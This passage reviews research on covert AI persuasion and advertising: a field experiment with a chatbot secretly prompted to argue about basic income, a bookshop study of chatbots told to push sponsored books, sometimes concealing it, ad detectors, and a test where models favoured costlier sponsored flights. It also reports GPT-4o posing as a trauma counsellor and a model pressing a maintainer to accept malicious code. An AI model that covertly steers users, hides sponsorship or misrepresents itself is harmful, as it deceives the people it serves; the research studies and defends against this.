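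- The stealth group (1,422 people) used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view of universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone.
- The control group (1,106) used the same chatbot without this instruction.
- The single-conversation group (632) also used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

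Basic income gave the chatbot a good chance to persuade people because many Americans have no firm opinion on it and it can come up naturally in conversations about jobs, money, taxes or automation. When one of these subjects arose, the stealth chatbot was instructed to explain the policy and add one or two sentences for or against it, at most once per conversation. If there was no natural opening, the chatbot was not to mention basic income. If another model judged a closing paragraph on basic income to be forced, the software deleted the paragraph before the participant saw it.

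The researchers expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to encounter the topic, but after five weeks only a third had. They added an economic news story to the service's daily digest, and a week later put suggested questions about economics and finance on the home page. All three groups received these additions, so the comparison remained fair. By the end, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to 60% of the stealth group. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken another 11 weeks.

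Even the original exposure rate was probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers paid every participant $4 for each week they held at least ten conversations. The table compares the results of the two kinds of persuasion.

| | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on a three-question index | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
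| Shift in support for $1,500 a month, in the direction argued | 1 pp | 21 pp |
| Typical length of the sentences naming basic income | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |
| When the researchers measured opinion | At the end of the eight weeks | Straight after the conversation |

The stealth effect is an intention-to-treat effect, so it includes people who never encountered the topic. It only just reached statistical significance in a preplanned one-sided test, and its 95% confidence interval ran from almost exactly zero to 0.069 SD. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected no effect and no sign of one building.

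### Why low exposure is only part of the explanation

Since 40% of the stealth group never encountered the topic, the effect on those who did must have been larger than 0.034. The calculation is the same as for the charity invitations in the section on measurement:

effect per exposed person = 0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.057 SD

This assumes that the hidden instruction had no effect on people whose chatbot never mentioned basic income, and that the comparison groups did not receive the same persuasion. Both assumptions are plausible, and the resulting estimate is still less than a sixth of the 0.36 SD from one overt conversation.

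Velez and colleagues used a stricter definition of exposure, counting only conversations in which the chatbot argued for its assigned side. The instruction raised the share of people who had at least one such conversation by 51 percentage points. This gives an effect of 0.068 SD per person reached (confidence interval 0.000 to 0.136). Even the top of that range is far below the effect of the overt conversation.

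The most obvious remaining difference is the dose, since a passing remark in a conversation about taxes is much weaker than a whole conversation devoted to changing someone's mind. More remarks did not seem to make up for this. The researchers used participants' earlier conversations to predict how often the stealth chatbot would have an opportunity to persuade them. The third of participants with the most predicted opportunities averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but their opinions did not shift more.

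The effect of a remark may fade quickly. Among participants who had an opening for the topic within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect per person reached was 0.14 SD. With a one-week window, it was 0.087 SD. But participants' own behaviour determined who had a recent opening, so these groups may have differed in other ways. Politeness towards the researchers may also have inflated the effect of the overt conversation.

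The models were capable of persuading people. In a separate experiment with 1,000 people, one conversation about basic income shifted opinion by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude. Hidden instructions can also work. In an earlier test on the same service, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot secretly instructed either to praise social media's effects on mental health or to give a balanced account. The praise shifted opinion by 0.17 SD relative to the balanced account, and 0.10 SD remained three weeks later. The main difference from the eight-week test was that participants had to discuss the subject.

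### Did people notice?

Participants noticed the stealth persuasion slightly. Compared with the control group, they were more likely to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD) and that it felt biased (by 0.12 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it (by 0.11 SD each).

Velez and colleagues argue that a company faces a dilemma, because a restrained chatbot has little effect, while one that raises politics more often or argues harder is easier to detect and may drive users away. The commercial harm is less certain than this suggests, since stealth participants trusted the chatbot about as much as the others did and sent about as many messages during the study. Their complaints, like the opinions in the petition study, may not predict what they would do.

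The experiment could also have underestimated the effect of covert persuasion for other reasons. The researchers changed only the system prompt and did not train the models to persuade. Participants had agreed that they might see persuasive material, which may have put them on their guard. A company could also slant the sources its chatbot relies on or favour one political side across many topics, although outsiders would have more chances to notice a bias that covered many topics.

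In other ways the experiment favoured the chatbot. Opinions on the policy it tested should be easy to change, and the researchers paid participants to keep chatting. They would expect an even smaller effect on a polarised issue or in a prominent election. Because the first result was so small, they cancelled a follow-up planned for four weeks later, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted.

### The argument over influence in the world

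Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls the conditions in most studies "easy-mode persuasion" because participants agree to pay attention, receive long and coherent arguments, and may not hold their views strongly. Outside a study, people can ignore the message. Simon makes a more cautious version of this argument, accepting that chatbots persuade but doubting that this ability translates easily into influence on society.

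The field experiment supports the point about attention but not the suggestion that study participants are unusually easy to persuade. The stealth group and the single-conversation group came from the same pool of volunteers, so their willingness to take part can't explain why one conversation had ten times the effect of eight weeks of occasional remarks.

Tadepalli also looks for signs of AI persuasion in the American midterm elections of November 2026. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters reported that only 1.7% replied. At that rate, a campaign that contacted 100,000 people would get replies from 1,700. Even if the chatbot won over one in ten of them, the campaign would gain only 170 supporters, some of whom might change their minds again before voting. A low response rate can therefore greatly limit a chatbot's effect, though chatbots are cheap enough that a campaign might still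 consider 170 votes worthwhile.

Tadepalli's other election evidence is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, about 90% of it by Republicans, who lost badly and did worse than the polls had predicted. But these adverts were not conversations with a chatbot. An election also has no control group, and the Republicans might have lost by more without the adverts. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT, in which none of the five operations reached much of a real audience. The operations OpenAI caught may not be typical of those it missed, and the report dates from 2024, so it is weak evidence about recent models.

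In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings but (probably) not*, written for the research group Forethought, Linch (2026) places AI between an average person and an average professional persuader. This is compatible with the victories over champion debaters because Linch defines persuasion much more broadly, to include building relationships, capturing attention and influencing large groups, none of which a ten-minute text chat tests. Linch also gives more weight to the lack of visible effects in the world than to the experiments, and doubts that gifts of less than a pound reveal much about ordinary donations.

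The same essay makes a good counterargument, that ethical rules may stop experiments from showing what chatbots can do. OpenAI had paid raters compare arguments by GPT-4o with people's posts on Change My View, the Reddit forum described earlier, and placed the model at about the 78th percentile. Researchers in Zurich later posted GPT-4o's replies on the forum without telling its users. By their measure, the model changed people's minds more often than 98% of human users did. It also lied about who it was, in one case posing as a trauma counsellor. The two percentiles come from different measures, so the gap between them doesn't show how much the deception helped. But people running a real influence campaign could use such deception, since no ethics board would forbid it.

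Influence can also do harm without reaching a mass audience. In *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has taken part in much of this research, cites reports of state-linked groups that used AI to invent job applicants and get them hired by Western companies. It also describes a cybersecurity test in which a model went beyond its instructions and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. In both cases, the targets were a few people with something valuable to give, so a low response rate across the population would not prevent the harm. AISI acknowledges that such cases don't show how often these attempts succeed.

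How often a chatbot has a chance to persuade also depends heavily on the subject. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that elections or voting came up in only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, and requests for advice on how to vote in about 0.01%. By contrast, users often ask what to do about personal decisions. Rahman and colleagues cite figures suggesting that over 200 million people a month ask AI for financial advice, and that one in five Americans who followed such advice acted on it immediately, without asking a follow-up question.

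## How far can a chatbot steer what people buy?

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026. By October 21, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the ads were available in 89 countries. More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, though only some of them see ads.

### Where the ads appear

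According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, adults on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan may see a labelled ad below an answer or while ChatGPT is generating an image. A separate system picks the ad, partly based on the subject of the conversation, so someone who asks for recipes may see an ad for meal kits. The model that writes the answers has no access to the ad unless the user shares it, and advertisers can't pay to change an answer. OpenAI also keeps ads out of conversations about health and politics. Users on the Free plan can switch ads off if they accept a lower limit on messages.

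Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, compared the official documents of six services as of May 2026:

| Service | Advertising, as the company describes it |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Labelled ads below the answer |
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads below the answer, with a line explaining how they relate to the conversation |
| Google AI Overviews | Ads above or below the AI summary, and in some markets within it |
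| Meta AI | No paid placement disclosed in the chat, but conversations may influence the ads people see on Meta's other platforms |
| Perplexity | Product listings that advertisers can't pay to appear in |
| Claude | No ads |

Qiu and Mei found no company that publicly described selling space inside a chatbot's sentences. This finding relies on the companies' own accounts, and outsiders would need the detectors and audits described in the next section to check them.

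Since September 2026, OpenAI has also been testing an ad format that is closer to a sales conversation. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*, reports that users who click certain ads can start a labelled chat with an agent sponsored by the advertiser. They can explain what they want, ask questions and follow a link to the advertiser's website. OpenAI keeps this chat separate from the user's original conversation.

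### A bookshop with secretly sponsored titles

The book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, introduced in the first section, tested both ordinary ad placement and a chatbot that actively sells. The 2,012 participants were Americans who read e-books at least one or two days a week. Each chose from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, priced at $7.40 on average, and expected to receive the book afterwards.

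Some participants used an ordinary search page. The others described what they wanted to a chatbot. It ran on one of five models, which were Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 235b. The chatbot searched the catalogue and received five matching books at a time, one of which the software had randomly designated as sponsored. There were five versions of the shop:

- **Search with placement.** Two sponsored books appeared at the top of each page of ten results, without a label.
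- **Chat with placement.** The chatbot showed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally.
- **Chat with persuasion.** The researchers instructed the model to persuade participants to choose sponsored books.
- **Labelled persuasion.** The model had the same aim, but participants saw an advance warning and "Sponsored" labels.
- **Concealed persuasion.** The researchers told the model to persuade subtly, so that participants wouldn't notice any bias.

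The sponsored books were chosen at random, so whichever of the five books a participant would have liked best had a one in five chance of being the sponsored one. About 20% of participants should therefore choose a sponsored book even if nobody promotes it, which makes the results easy to interpret.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search with placement | 22.4% | 2.9% |
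| Chat with placement | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The first column of results is the share of participants whose final choice was a sponsored book, averaged so that each of the five models counts equally. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities:

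influence = P(product chosen, with promotion) − P(product chosen, without promotion)

With the persuasive chatbot, 61.2% of participants chose a sponsored book, compared with the 20% who would have done so without promotion, a difference of 41.2 percentage points. The chatbot therefore redirected about half of the 80% who would otherwise have chosen an unsponsored book (41.2 / 80 = 52%), assuming that it put nobody off a sponsored book. The concealed version redirected about a quarter.

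Placing sponsored books first had little effect by itself. The result for the search page was not reliably above 20%. The chatbot that only showed sponsored books first did slightly better than chance, but its lead over the search page could have been luck. Telling the same chatbot to persuade added 34.4 percentage points, so the danger came much more from the instruction to sell than from the chat format. The five models did not differ reliably, so a company would probably not have needed a particular model to get this effect.

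These figures don't estimate the effect of today's ads in ChatGPT. If OpenAI's description is accurate, those ads are more like the placement versions, because the model's answers aren't meant to sell anything.

### What participants noticed

To measure detection, the researchers asked participants after the task whether they had noticed any bias or promotion. Those who said yes then named the products they thought the system had favoured, and their score was the share of those products that were sponsored. Participants who had noticed nothing scored zero. Someone who named two books, one of them sponsored, would score 50%.

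The scores are low mainly because many participants noticed no bias. With the persuasive chatbot, only 22.3% reported any, but their answers about which book it was pushing were 80.1% accurate on average. Multiplying the two figures (0.223 × 0.801) gives the 17.9% in the table.

The 35.1% score for the labelled version is harder to interpret, because it isn't the share of people who saw or understood the labels. Someone could have read every label and still scored zero by answering that the chatbot wasn't biased, perhaps because it had been open about the sponsorship. Salvi and colleagues nonetheless say that nearly two in three participants failed to identify the promoted products despite the labels.

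### How the chatbots sold the books

The chatbots praised the sponsored books and also made the alternatives sound less attractive. Salvi and colleagues had three language models look for 11 techniques in each book description, and counted a technique only when all three found it. The table compares how often the chatbots used some of these techniques for sponsored and unsponsored books. A positive number means they used the technique more for sponsored ones.

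| Feature of the description | Told to persuade | Told to persuade subtly |
|---|---|---|
| Links the book to the reader's tastes | +65 pp | +33 pp |
| Adds caveats or warnings | −55 pp | −38 pp |
| Is flat and minimal | −42 pp | −8 pp |
| Length | +67 words | +29 words |

Outright lies about a book, such as an invented award, were rare, with a difference of only 3 points. A chatbot could therefore steer people while saying little that was demonstrably false.

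Participants were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the model added caveats about the other books, described them flatly or tailored its praise of the sponsored book to the participant. The first two techniques were most strongly linked to that choice. Enthusiastic language had no detectable link, probably because the models used it for nearly every sponsored book, which left little variation to analyse. As with the strategies in the charity conversations, these links may not be causal.

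The typed bookselling chatbot had a large effect and the chatbot in the sustainability study had almost none, perhaps because the bookselling chatbot controlled the whole comparison. It searched the catalogue, described each option and could answer questions just before the choice. In the sustainability study, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn had the chatbot talk about packaging and the environment, and participants then chose between fixed pairs of products on a separate screen. The studies also differed in their products and participants, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

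### What the label and the concealment changed

The warning and labels reduced the share who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from a reduction of 15.2 points to an increase of 3.8, so labels might still have a moderate effect. The researchers ran the labelled and concealed versions in February 2026, a few weeks after the other three, so participants in the two rounds could have differed slightly. More than half of the people who received a warning still chose a sponsored book, compared with the 20% expected without promotion.

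One reason may be that a label marks only the promoted book and doesn't disclose that the chatbot described the other four without enthusiasm for commercial reasons. The models also sometimes used the label to present sponsorship as a sign of quality.

Labels can be worthwhile even if they change few choices, because people may want to know who is paying for advice. They also matter legally. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites the US Federal Trade Commission's policy that advertising is deceptive if it misleads consumers into thinking it is independent or impartial.

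Concealment made the chatbot less persuasive. With the concealing chatbot, the share of people choosing a sponsored book was 20.5 percentage points lower than with the ordinary persuasive chatbot and 14.8 points lower than with the labelled one. The second comparison is more reliable because the researchers randomly assigned people to those two versions during the same round. To avoid suspicion, the models tailored their praise less and described the other books more fully. In the researchers' analysis, differences in the use of the 11 techniques accounted for 11.8 of the 20.5 points.

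A company that wants to hide its promotion therefore gives up some sales, much as the covert political chatbot in the eight-week experiment had to limit its persuasion. But the restrained bookseller still doubled the rate expected by chance. A company might accept the lost sales if it feared losing customers who noticed the bias.

### The book or a dollar

Choosing a book in an experiment costs nothing, so Salvi and colleagues also tested how much participants valued their choice by offering each person the book or $1 in cash. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, depending on the version of the shop, and no difference between versions was statistically significant. In a pilot study that offered $2, almost everyone took the cash.

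Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots convinced people, because people who had only given in to pressure would have swapped the book for cash more often. The evidence for this is limited. With about 400 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is six to seven percentage points, so the test could have missed a modest drop in how much people valued the book. The sponsored book was also one of five that matched the participant's request, and many people may have been almost as happy with any of them. Steering would do more harm if the sponsored product were overpriced or unsuitable.

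About two thirds of participants preferred a dollar to a book that typically cost several times as much. Most of them evidently didn't care greatly about the book they had picked, and people may be harder to steer when they are spending their own money on something they badly want. (The researchers later found that they couldn't deliver the e-books and paid participants the price instead, but nobody knew this during the experiment.)

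After the first decision, the researchers explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and offered the dollar again. The share keeping their book barely changed in the search group (−1.2 points). It fell by 3.2 points among people whose chatbot had only placed sponsored books first, and by about 5 points in each of the three persuasion groups. Since fewer than 40% had kept the book at first, a 5-point drop is roughly one in eight of those who had kept it.

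Salvi and colleagues attribute the drop to resentment of manipulation, but the drop was just as large in the labelled group, whose members already knew about the promotion. They may have reacted to the fuller explanation, which presented the experiment as a study of manipulation by AI, or given the answer that seemed appropriate after it. Most people who had kept their book still wanted it, so disclosure after the sale would have undone only a small part of the effect.

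### What people say about ads in answers

Werner and colleagues reported in 2024 that a conversational AI could steer consumers without detection, and Zac and Gal studied the effects of AI recommenders in *The Price of Advice* (2025). Salvi and colleagues describe these earlier experiments as limited to simple choices between two options or to constrained laboratory settings. Their own experiment used a large catalogue and a product that participants expected to receive.

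In April 2025, Xu and colleagues asked 48 people about ads in chatbot answers, and 64.6% called them unacceptable, while 4.2% found them acceptable. The most common worry was about trust and objectivity, including hidden ads. The sample is too small to represent the public, and few people had seen such ads at the time.

People may dislike the idea of these ads and still not object to an answer that contains one. *Ads that Talk Back* (Tang et al., 2025) studied ads inside chatbot answers with 179 participants. Qiu and Mei cite it, the book experiment and several other studies as evidence that users often miss such ads and can find the answers at least as helpful as ad-free ones. If so, a company can't rely on satisfaction ratings to reveal hidden promotion. Participants in the book experiment were more satisfied with every chatbot than with the search page, but no more confident that their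 book was a good fit.

Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, tested whether an ad's position matters when the answer stays the same. In each of 258 conversations, they inserted a matching ad before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it, both with and without a sponsorship label. People compared the versions two at a time on six questions, such as which read more smoothly, which seemed less manipulative and which ad they would rather click. This gave 18,576 judgments (258 conversations × 6 pairs of positions × 6 questions × 2 label conditions).

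Ai and colleagues found that people tended to like an answer less when its ad was in a more noticeable position, so what suits an advertiser may annoy the user. When the ad was labelled, people's preference shifted towards having it at the end of the answer, where ChatGPT usually shows its ads. This gives companies an incentive to leave ads unlabelled, because an ad in the middle of an answer may read naturally only if nobody recognises it as an ad. The study measured preferences and imagined clicks, so its results don't show which position would sell more.

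Eight leading language models were poor substitutes for the human judges. Even the most consistent ones reversed about a quarter of their decisions when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. Models picking the winning argument on Reddit had the same weakness.

### Would a better-timed warning help?

In the book experiment, participants read the warning before they started shopping, so they may have stopped thinking about it by the time the chatbot praised a particular book. A warning might work better if it appeared just as the chatbot tried to influence them.

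Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn cite research in which people rarely recognised manipulative messages in a conversation but complied less after a "just-in-time" warning. They don't say how much compliance fell. The book experiment doesn't contradict this result, because it tested only an early warning combined with labels. To find out whether timing makes the difference, researchers would have to randomly assign shoppers to see the same warning at different moments.

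A timely warning also requires something that can recognise the sales pitch as it happens. A company that openly promotes products could have its software add the warning, but one that hides its promotion has no reason to, so an independent detector would have to provide it.

Salvi and colleagues favour more structural remedies, such as separating the system that recommends products from commercial goals, letting independent auditors inspect system prompts, and restricting the persuasive techniques that shopping chatbots may use. Their placement results offer some support for the first idea, since sponsored books gained little when the model wasn't told to sell them. But they didn't test a shop where one system recommended products and another displayed ads.

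### When the user brings up the purchase

In the eight-week political experiment, the chatbot seldom had a natural opportunity to mention basic income, and its passing remarks had little effect. Both problems seem less serious in shopping. A user who asks which headphones to buy has already raised the subject and wants a recommendation, so a biased chatbot could use the whole reply to steer them, as the bookselling models did.

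Such conversations are also fairly common. eMarketer's *OpenAI says ChatGPT ad revenues have grown 25% in weeks* quotes an OpenAI executive as saying 20% of ChatGPT's users show "commercial intent". Salvi and colleagues cite industry figures that 30% to 45% of American consumers use generative AI to research and compare products. These are percentages of people rather than conversations, so they can't be compared directly with the 0.5% of Claude conversations that concerned elections or voting. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in reporting a high number. Still, chatbots very probably have far more chances to influence purchases than votes.

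More opportunities to steer shoppers don't guarantee an effect as large as the one in the bookshop. Salvi and colleagues asked participants not to look up the books online, so the chatbot was almost their only source of information. Shoppers at home can read reviews, compare prices or ask a different chatbot, and they may return to a brand they already trust. They can also learn from a bad purchase, whereas the experiment covered a single session of about 11 minutes. But a real advertiser would promote its product to the people most likely to want it, while the researchers chose the sponsored books at random. A field experiment like the one on basic income, with real purchases as the outcome, could show which of these differences matters most.

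## How are hidden sales recommendations detected?

Researchers look for hidden sales recommendations in two ways. Some train software to recognise advertising in the wording of an answer, as an ad blocker for chatbots would have to. Others test the system that writes the answers by changing a commercial incentive and recording whether the recommendations change. Users need such tools because few of them notice the promotion themselves, as the bookshop experiment showed.

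### A collection of answers with and without ads

A text detector has to learn from examples, but there is no public collection of real ads in chatbot answers. Schmidt, Zelch and colleagues (2024) therefore created their own examples for *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search*. Generated native ads are ads that a language model writes into an otherwise ordinary answer.

1. They chose ten commercial subjects, such as banking, cars and holidays. For each one they collected up to 500 of the search queries that advertisers compete for most, which gave 4,868 queries.
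2. They put each query twice to two AI search engines, YouChat and Microsoft Copilot, and kept 11,303 English answers of four to twelve sentences.
3. With GPT-4's help, they listed 100 products or brands for each subject, along with qualities an advertiser might want to emphasise.
4. They matched each query with two suitable products and had GPT-4 work one of them into the original answer. They kept only the versions in which a single sentence had changed, which left 6,041 answers with ads.

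This collection, Webis Generated Native Ads 2024, records exactly where each ad begins and ends. Its weakness is that GPT-4 wrote all the ads. It introduced 399 of them with the phrase "for those who", so a detector could score well by learning GPT-4's typical phrasing.

The 2025 version is larger and more varied, with 44,727 answers, of which 13,996 contain an ad (Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026, *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*). The original answers came from four AI search engines, the products came from real sponsored search results, and several language models wrote the ads. The ads are still synthetic, because no advertiser paid to put them in an answer.

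### Two ways of reading an answer

In one example from the 2025 collection, a user asks for a cheap cold brew coffee maker. The answer lists three machines, then asks whether the user would like cold brew on the go and praises a bottle from a tea company.

The detectors built by Schmidt and colleagues examine two neighbouring sentences at a time. Some training pairs include an ad sentence, while others have the original sentence in its place. From these pairs, the detectors learn to distinguish a natural continuation from one interrupted by an ad. In the coffee answer, such a detector might respond to the jump from the list of machines to the question about drinking on the go. The researchers built one version from MiniLM and another from MPNet, both small language models that represent sentences as numbers instead of writing text.

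Heineking and colleagues also trained token classifiers, which label every token (a word or part of a word) in the answer:

| Part of the coffee answer | Label |
|---|---|
| "These options should help you" | Outside the ad |
| "Cold Brew Tea Bottle" | Product |
| "Bird & Blend Tea Co." | Advertiser |
| "offers a large 750ml capacity" | Other advertising text |

A token classifier processes the whole answer at once, so it can connect a compliment in one sentence with a product name in another. It also shows where the ad is, and an ad blocker needs that location to remove the ad.

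### How well the first detectors worked

Precision and recall, which researchers also used for the classifier of persuasion strategies, describe how well a detector works:

precision = correct flags / all flags

recall = correct flags / all answers with ads

Suppose 100 answers contain ads, and a detector flags 90 of them along with 30 ad-free answers. Its recall is 90/100 = 90% and its precision is 90/120 = 75%. Researchers often combine the two in an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.82 here.

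On the 2024 collection, the small specialised models did much better than GPT-4, which had no special training for the task:

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| MPNet, sentence pairs | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| MiniLM, sentence pairs | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4 | 0.48 | 0.77 |

The specialised models did somewhat worse on subjects they had not seen in training. When Schmidt and colleagues left holidays out of the training data, MPNet still found nearly every holiday ad, but its precision fell to 0.84.

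Some of GPT-4's many false alarms were reasonable. Schmidt and colleagues showed 50 of them to three people without saying which answers contained an ad, and in 26 cases at least two of the three also saw advertising. No ads had been inserted into these answers, but when someone searches for a brand, the search engine often draws on the company's own website and copies its tone. MPNet, for example, flagged an unaltered answer that praised JetBlue Vacations for making it easy to book flights and hotels together.

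Schmidt and colleagues count such flags as correct for ad blocking, since a user may want less promotional language whoever is responsible for it. But the flags are wrong for finding out whether someone paid. The same three people also recognised 47 of 50 inserted ads that GPT-4 had missed, but they were looking for ads, which shoppers usually don't do.

### The Touché competition

Touché is a yearly series of research competitions on argumentation and opinion-forming. In 2025 it added a task on ads in AI search answers, called *Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2025*. One part was to write answers that promote a given product inconspicuously, and the other was to decide whether a given answer contains an ad. *Overview of Touché 2025* (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the task received 17 entries from four teams. All four tried detection, mostly with small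 models they had trained for the purpose.

Dutta, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *IU-NLP at Touché*, report almost perfect F1 scores for detection, between 0.99 and 1.00. High scores like these may not mean that a detector can find subtler ads. Kim, Coelho and colleagues (2025), in *TeamCMU at Touché*, found that a simple classifier was right about 98% of the time on 2024 answers it had not seen, but failed on ads that fitted more naturally into the text. They concluded that the 2024 ads contain patterns that are easy to detect.

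Kim and colleagues then trained their detector on two harder kinds of example. Some promoted a product only indirectly. Others were neutral, factual passages about real products, which teach a detector that a passage can name a brand without being an ad.

The 2026 competition used the 2025 collection, but its tasks were closer to what an ad blocker has to do. Touché's *Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2026* has three tasks: deciding whether an answer contains an ad, marking the exact characters that belong to it, and rewriting the answer without it. People and a language model then rate the rewritten answers for fluency, relevance and correctness. In the coffee example, a blocker could cut the ending, but removing an ad from the middle of a paragraph may require rewriting the text around it.

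### When advertisers change their style

Advertisers may try to evade a detector by changing the style of their ads. Heineking and colleagues tested this with four styles, based on two distinctions from marketing research. An overt ad promotes the product openly, while a covert one mentions it in passing, perhaps as one option among several. A rational ad gives reasons such as price or battery life, while an emotional one appeals to feelings such as joy or nostalgia.

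The researchers took the 1,904 test answers with ads and had language models write new ads for the same products in each style. They did this once with the models that had written the training ads and once with newer ones, including GPT-5 mini. The table gives the recall of three detectors. The token classifier uses the ModernBERT model, and the word-based classifier only checks which words appear in a sentence.

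| Ads in the test | MiniLM, sentence pairs | ModernBERT, tokens | Word-based classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same style and models as in training | 0.938 | 0.998 | 0.914 |
| Overt and emotional, new models | 0.932 | 0.999 | 0.711 |
| Overt and rational, new models | 0.805 | 0.997 | 0.674 |
| Covert and emotional, new models | 0.712 | 0.988 | 0.431 |
| Covert and rational, new models | 0.627 | 0.989 | 0.430 |

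MiniLM missed more than a third of the covert, rational ads from new models. Its precision was still 0.965, so checking only whether its flags were correct would not have revealed the problem. ModernBERT missed at most 22 of the 1,904 ads in any style. Heineking and colleagues suggest that it performs better because it processes each word in the context of the full answer. They also suspect that emotional ads are easier to detect because they need extra vocabulary.

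The best detector was much less reliable at marking the exact product name, advertiser and advertising text than at detecting whether an answer contained an ad. Its F1 score for marking them was 0.80 on the original test and 0.69 on covert, rational ads from new models. The scoring is strict, since one extra word counts as a miss, but a blocker that correctly detects an ad could still delete the wrong words. ModernBERT may also be too demanding for some phones, and the lighter word-based classifier performed worst on new styles.

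In all nine versions of the test, a model added each ad to an answer that another system had already finished. The detectors may partly recognise the join between the two texts. A company could avoid a join by having its chatbot write the whole answer with the sponsor in mind, a case Heineking and colleagues plan to study. Their results so far show that ModernBERT can handle a change of style, but leave open whether it can handle ads produced in a different way.

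### Why most flags could be wrong

A detector's precision depends on how common ads are. In the original test, 31% of the answers contained an ad. Ads may be far rarer in real chatbot answers, and if so, a larger share of the answers a detector flags will be false alarms, even if its error rates stay the same.

Heineking and colleagues don't calculate the size of this effect, but it follows from their scores for ModernBERT, a precision of 0.995 and a recall of 0.998:

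1. A recall of 0.998 means that the detector found about 1,900 of the 1,904 ads.
2. A precision of 0.995 means that 0.5% of its flags were wrong, or about 10 false alarms.
3. The test had 4,316 ad-free answers, so the false alarm rate was 10 / 4,316, or about 0.2%.

Now suppose that only one answer in 1,000 contains an ad. Among a million answers, 1,000 have ads, and the detector finds 998 of them. It also flags about 2,200 of the 999,000 ad-free answers. The share of flags that are right is therefore

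998 / (998 + 2,200) ≈ 31%

The same arithmetic gives these results for other assumptions:

| Answers that contain an ad | Flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 31% (the test) | 99.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 82% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 31% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4% |

These figures are rough because they depend on only about ten false alarms. Given chance variation alone, the true value of the 31% figure could be anywhere from about 19% to 47%. The test queries were also mostly commercial, and answers to such queries often sound promotional even when nobody has paid for a recommendation. A detector might raise fewer false alarms on questions about homework or history.

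How much false positives matter depends on how the detector is used. Someone running an ad blocker may not mind occasionally losing a sentence that isn't an ad, but a regulator would need much more than one flagged answer to accuse a company of secret advertising.

### Bias that leaves no trace in the wording

A company's chatbot can also favour a sponsor without using promotional language. Suppose a user asks for headphones under $100, and the chatbot describes three pairs in the same neutral tone. The maker of the first pair pays for the top position, and the chatbot has left out a better pair whose maker pays nothing. Every sentence is accurate, and an impartial adviser might have given the same answer. Even a perfect detector of advertising language would miss this favouritism.

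An auditor can detect this kind of bias with a counterfactual audit, which means running the system with and without the commercial incentive, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the answers. The calculation is the one Qiu and Mei use for commercial influence, but with the chatbot's recommendations in place of shoppers' choices.

Language models generate text partly at random, so the auditor has to repeat each version many times. Suppose the chatbot recommends a product in 60 of 100 runs when the product's maker pays and in 45 of 100 when it doesn't. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 14. A hundred runs of each version can therefore reveal strong favouritism but not a slight preference. The bookshop experiment applied a similar idea to human shoppers.

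### The sponsored flight that cost twice as much

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 language models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The system prompt named certain airlines as sponsors and encouraged the model to favour them, but did not require it to. A user then asked for a flight, and the model had to choose between two flights, a sponsored one and another that cost nearly half as much.

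Averaged over different users and levels of reasoning, 18 of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The models differed widely:

| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% |

The researchers chose the sponsoring airlines at random in every trial, so a model's bias toward a particular airline can't explain the results. But the sponsored flight was always the expensive one, and the main experiment had no runs without a sponsor, so the 83% isn't an estimate of how much sponsorship changed the recommendations. Without a sponsor, a model would presumably recommend the cheaper of two similar flights almost every time, at least to a user on a budget. It's less clear what it would recommend to a wealthy user, since it might treat the more expensive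 flight as better for them. The models did recommend the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well off (64.1%) than to those who seemed poorer (48.6%).

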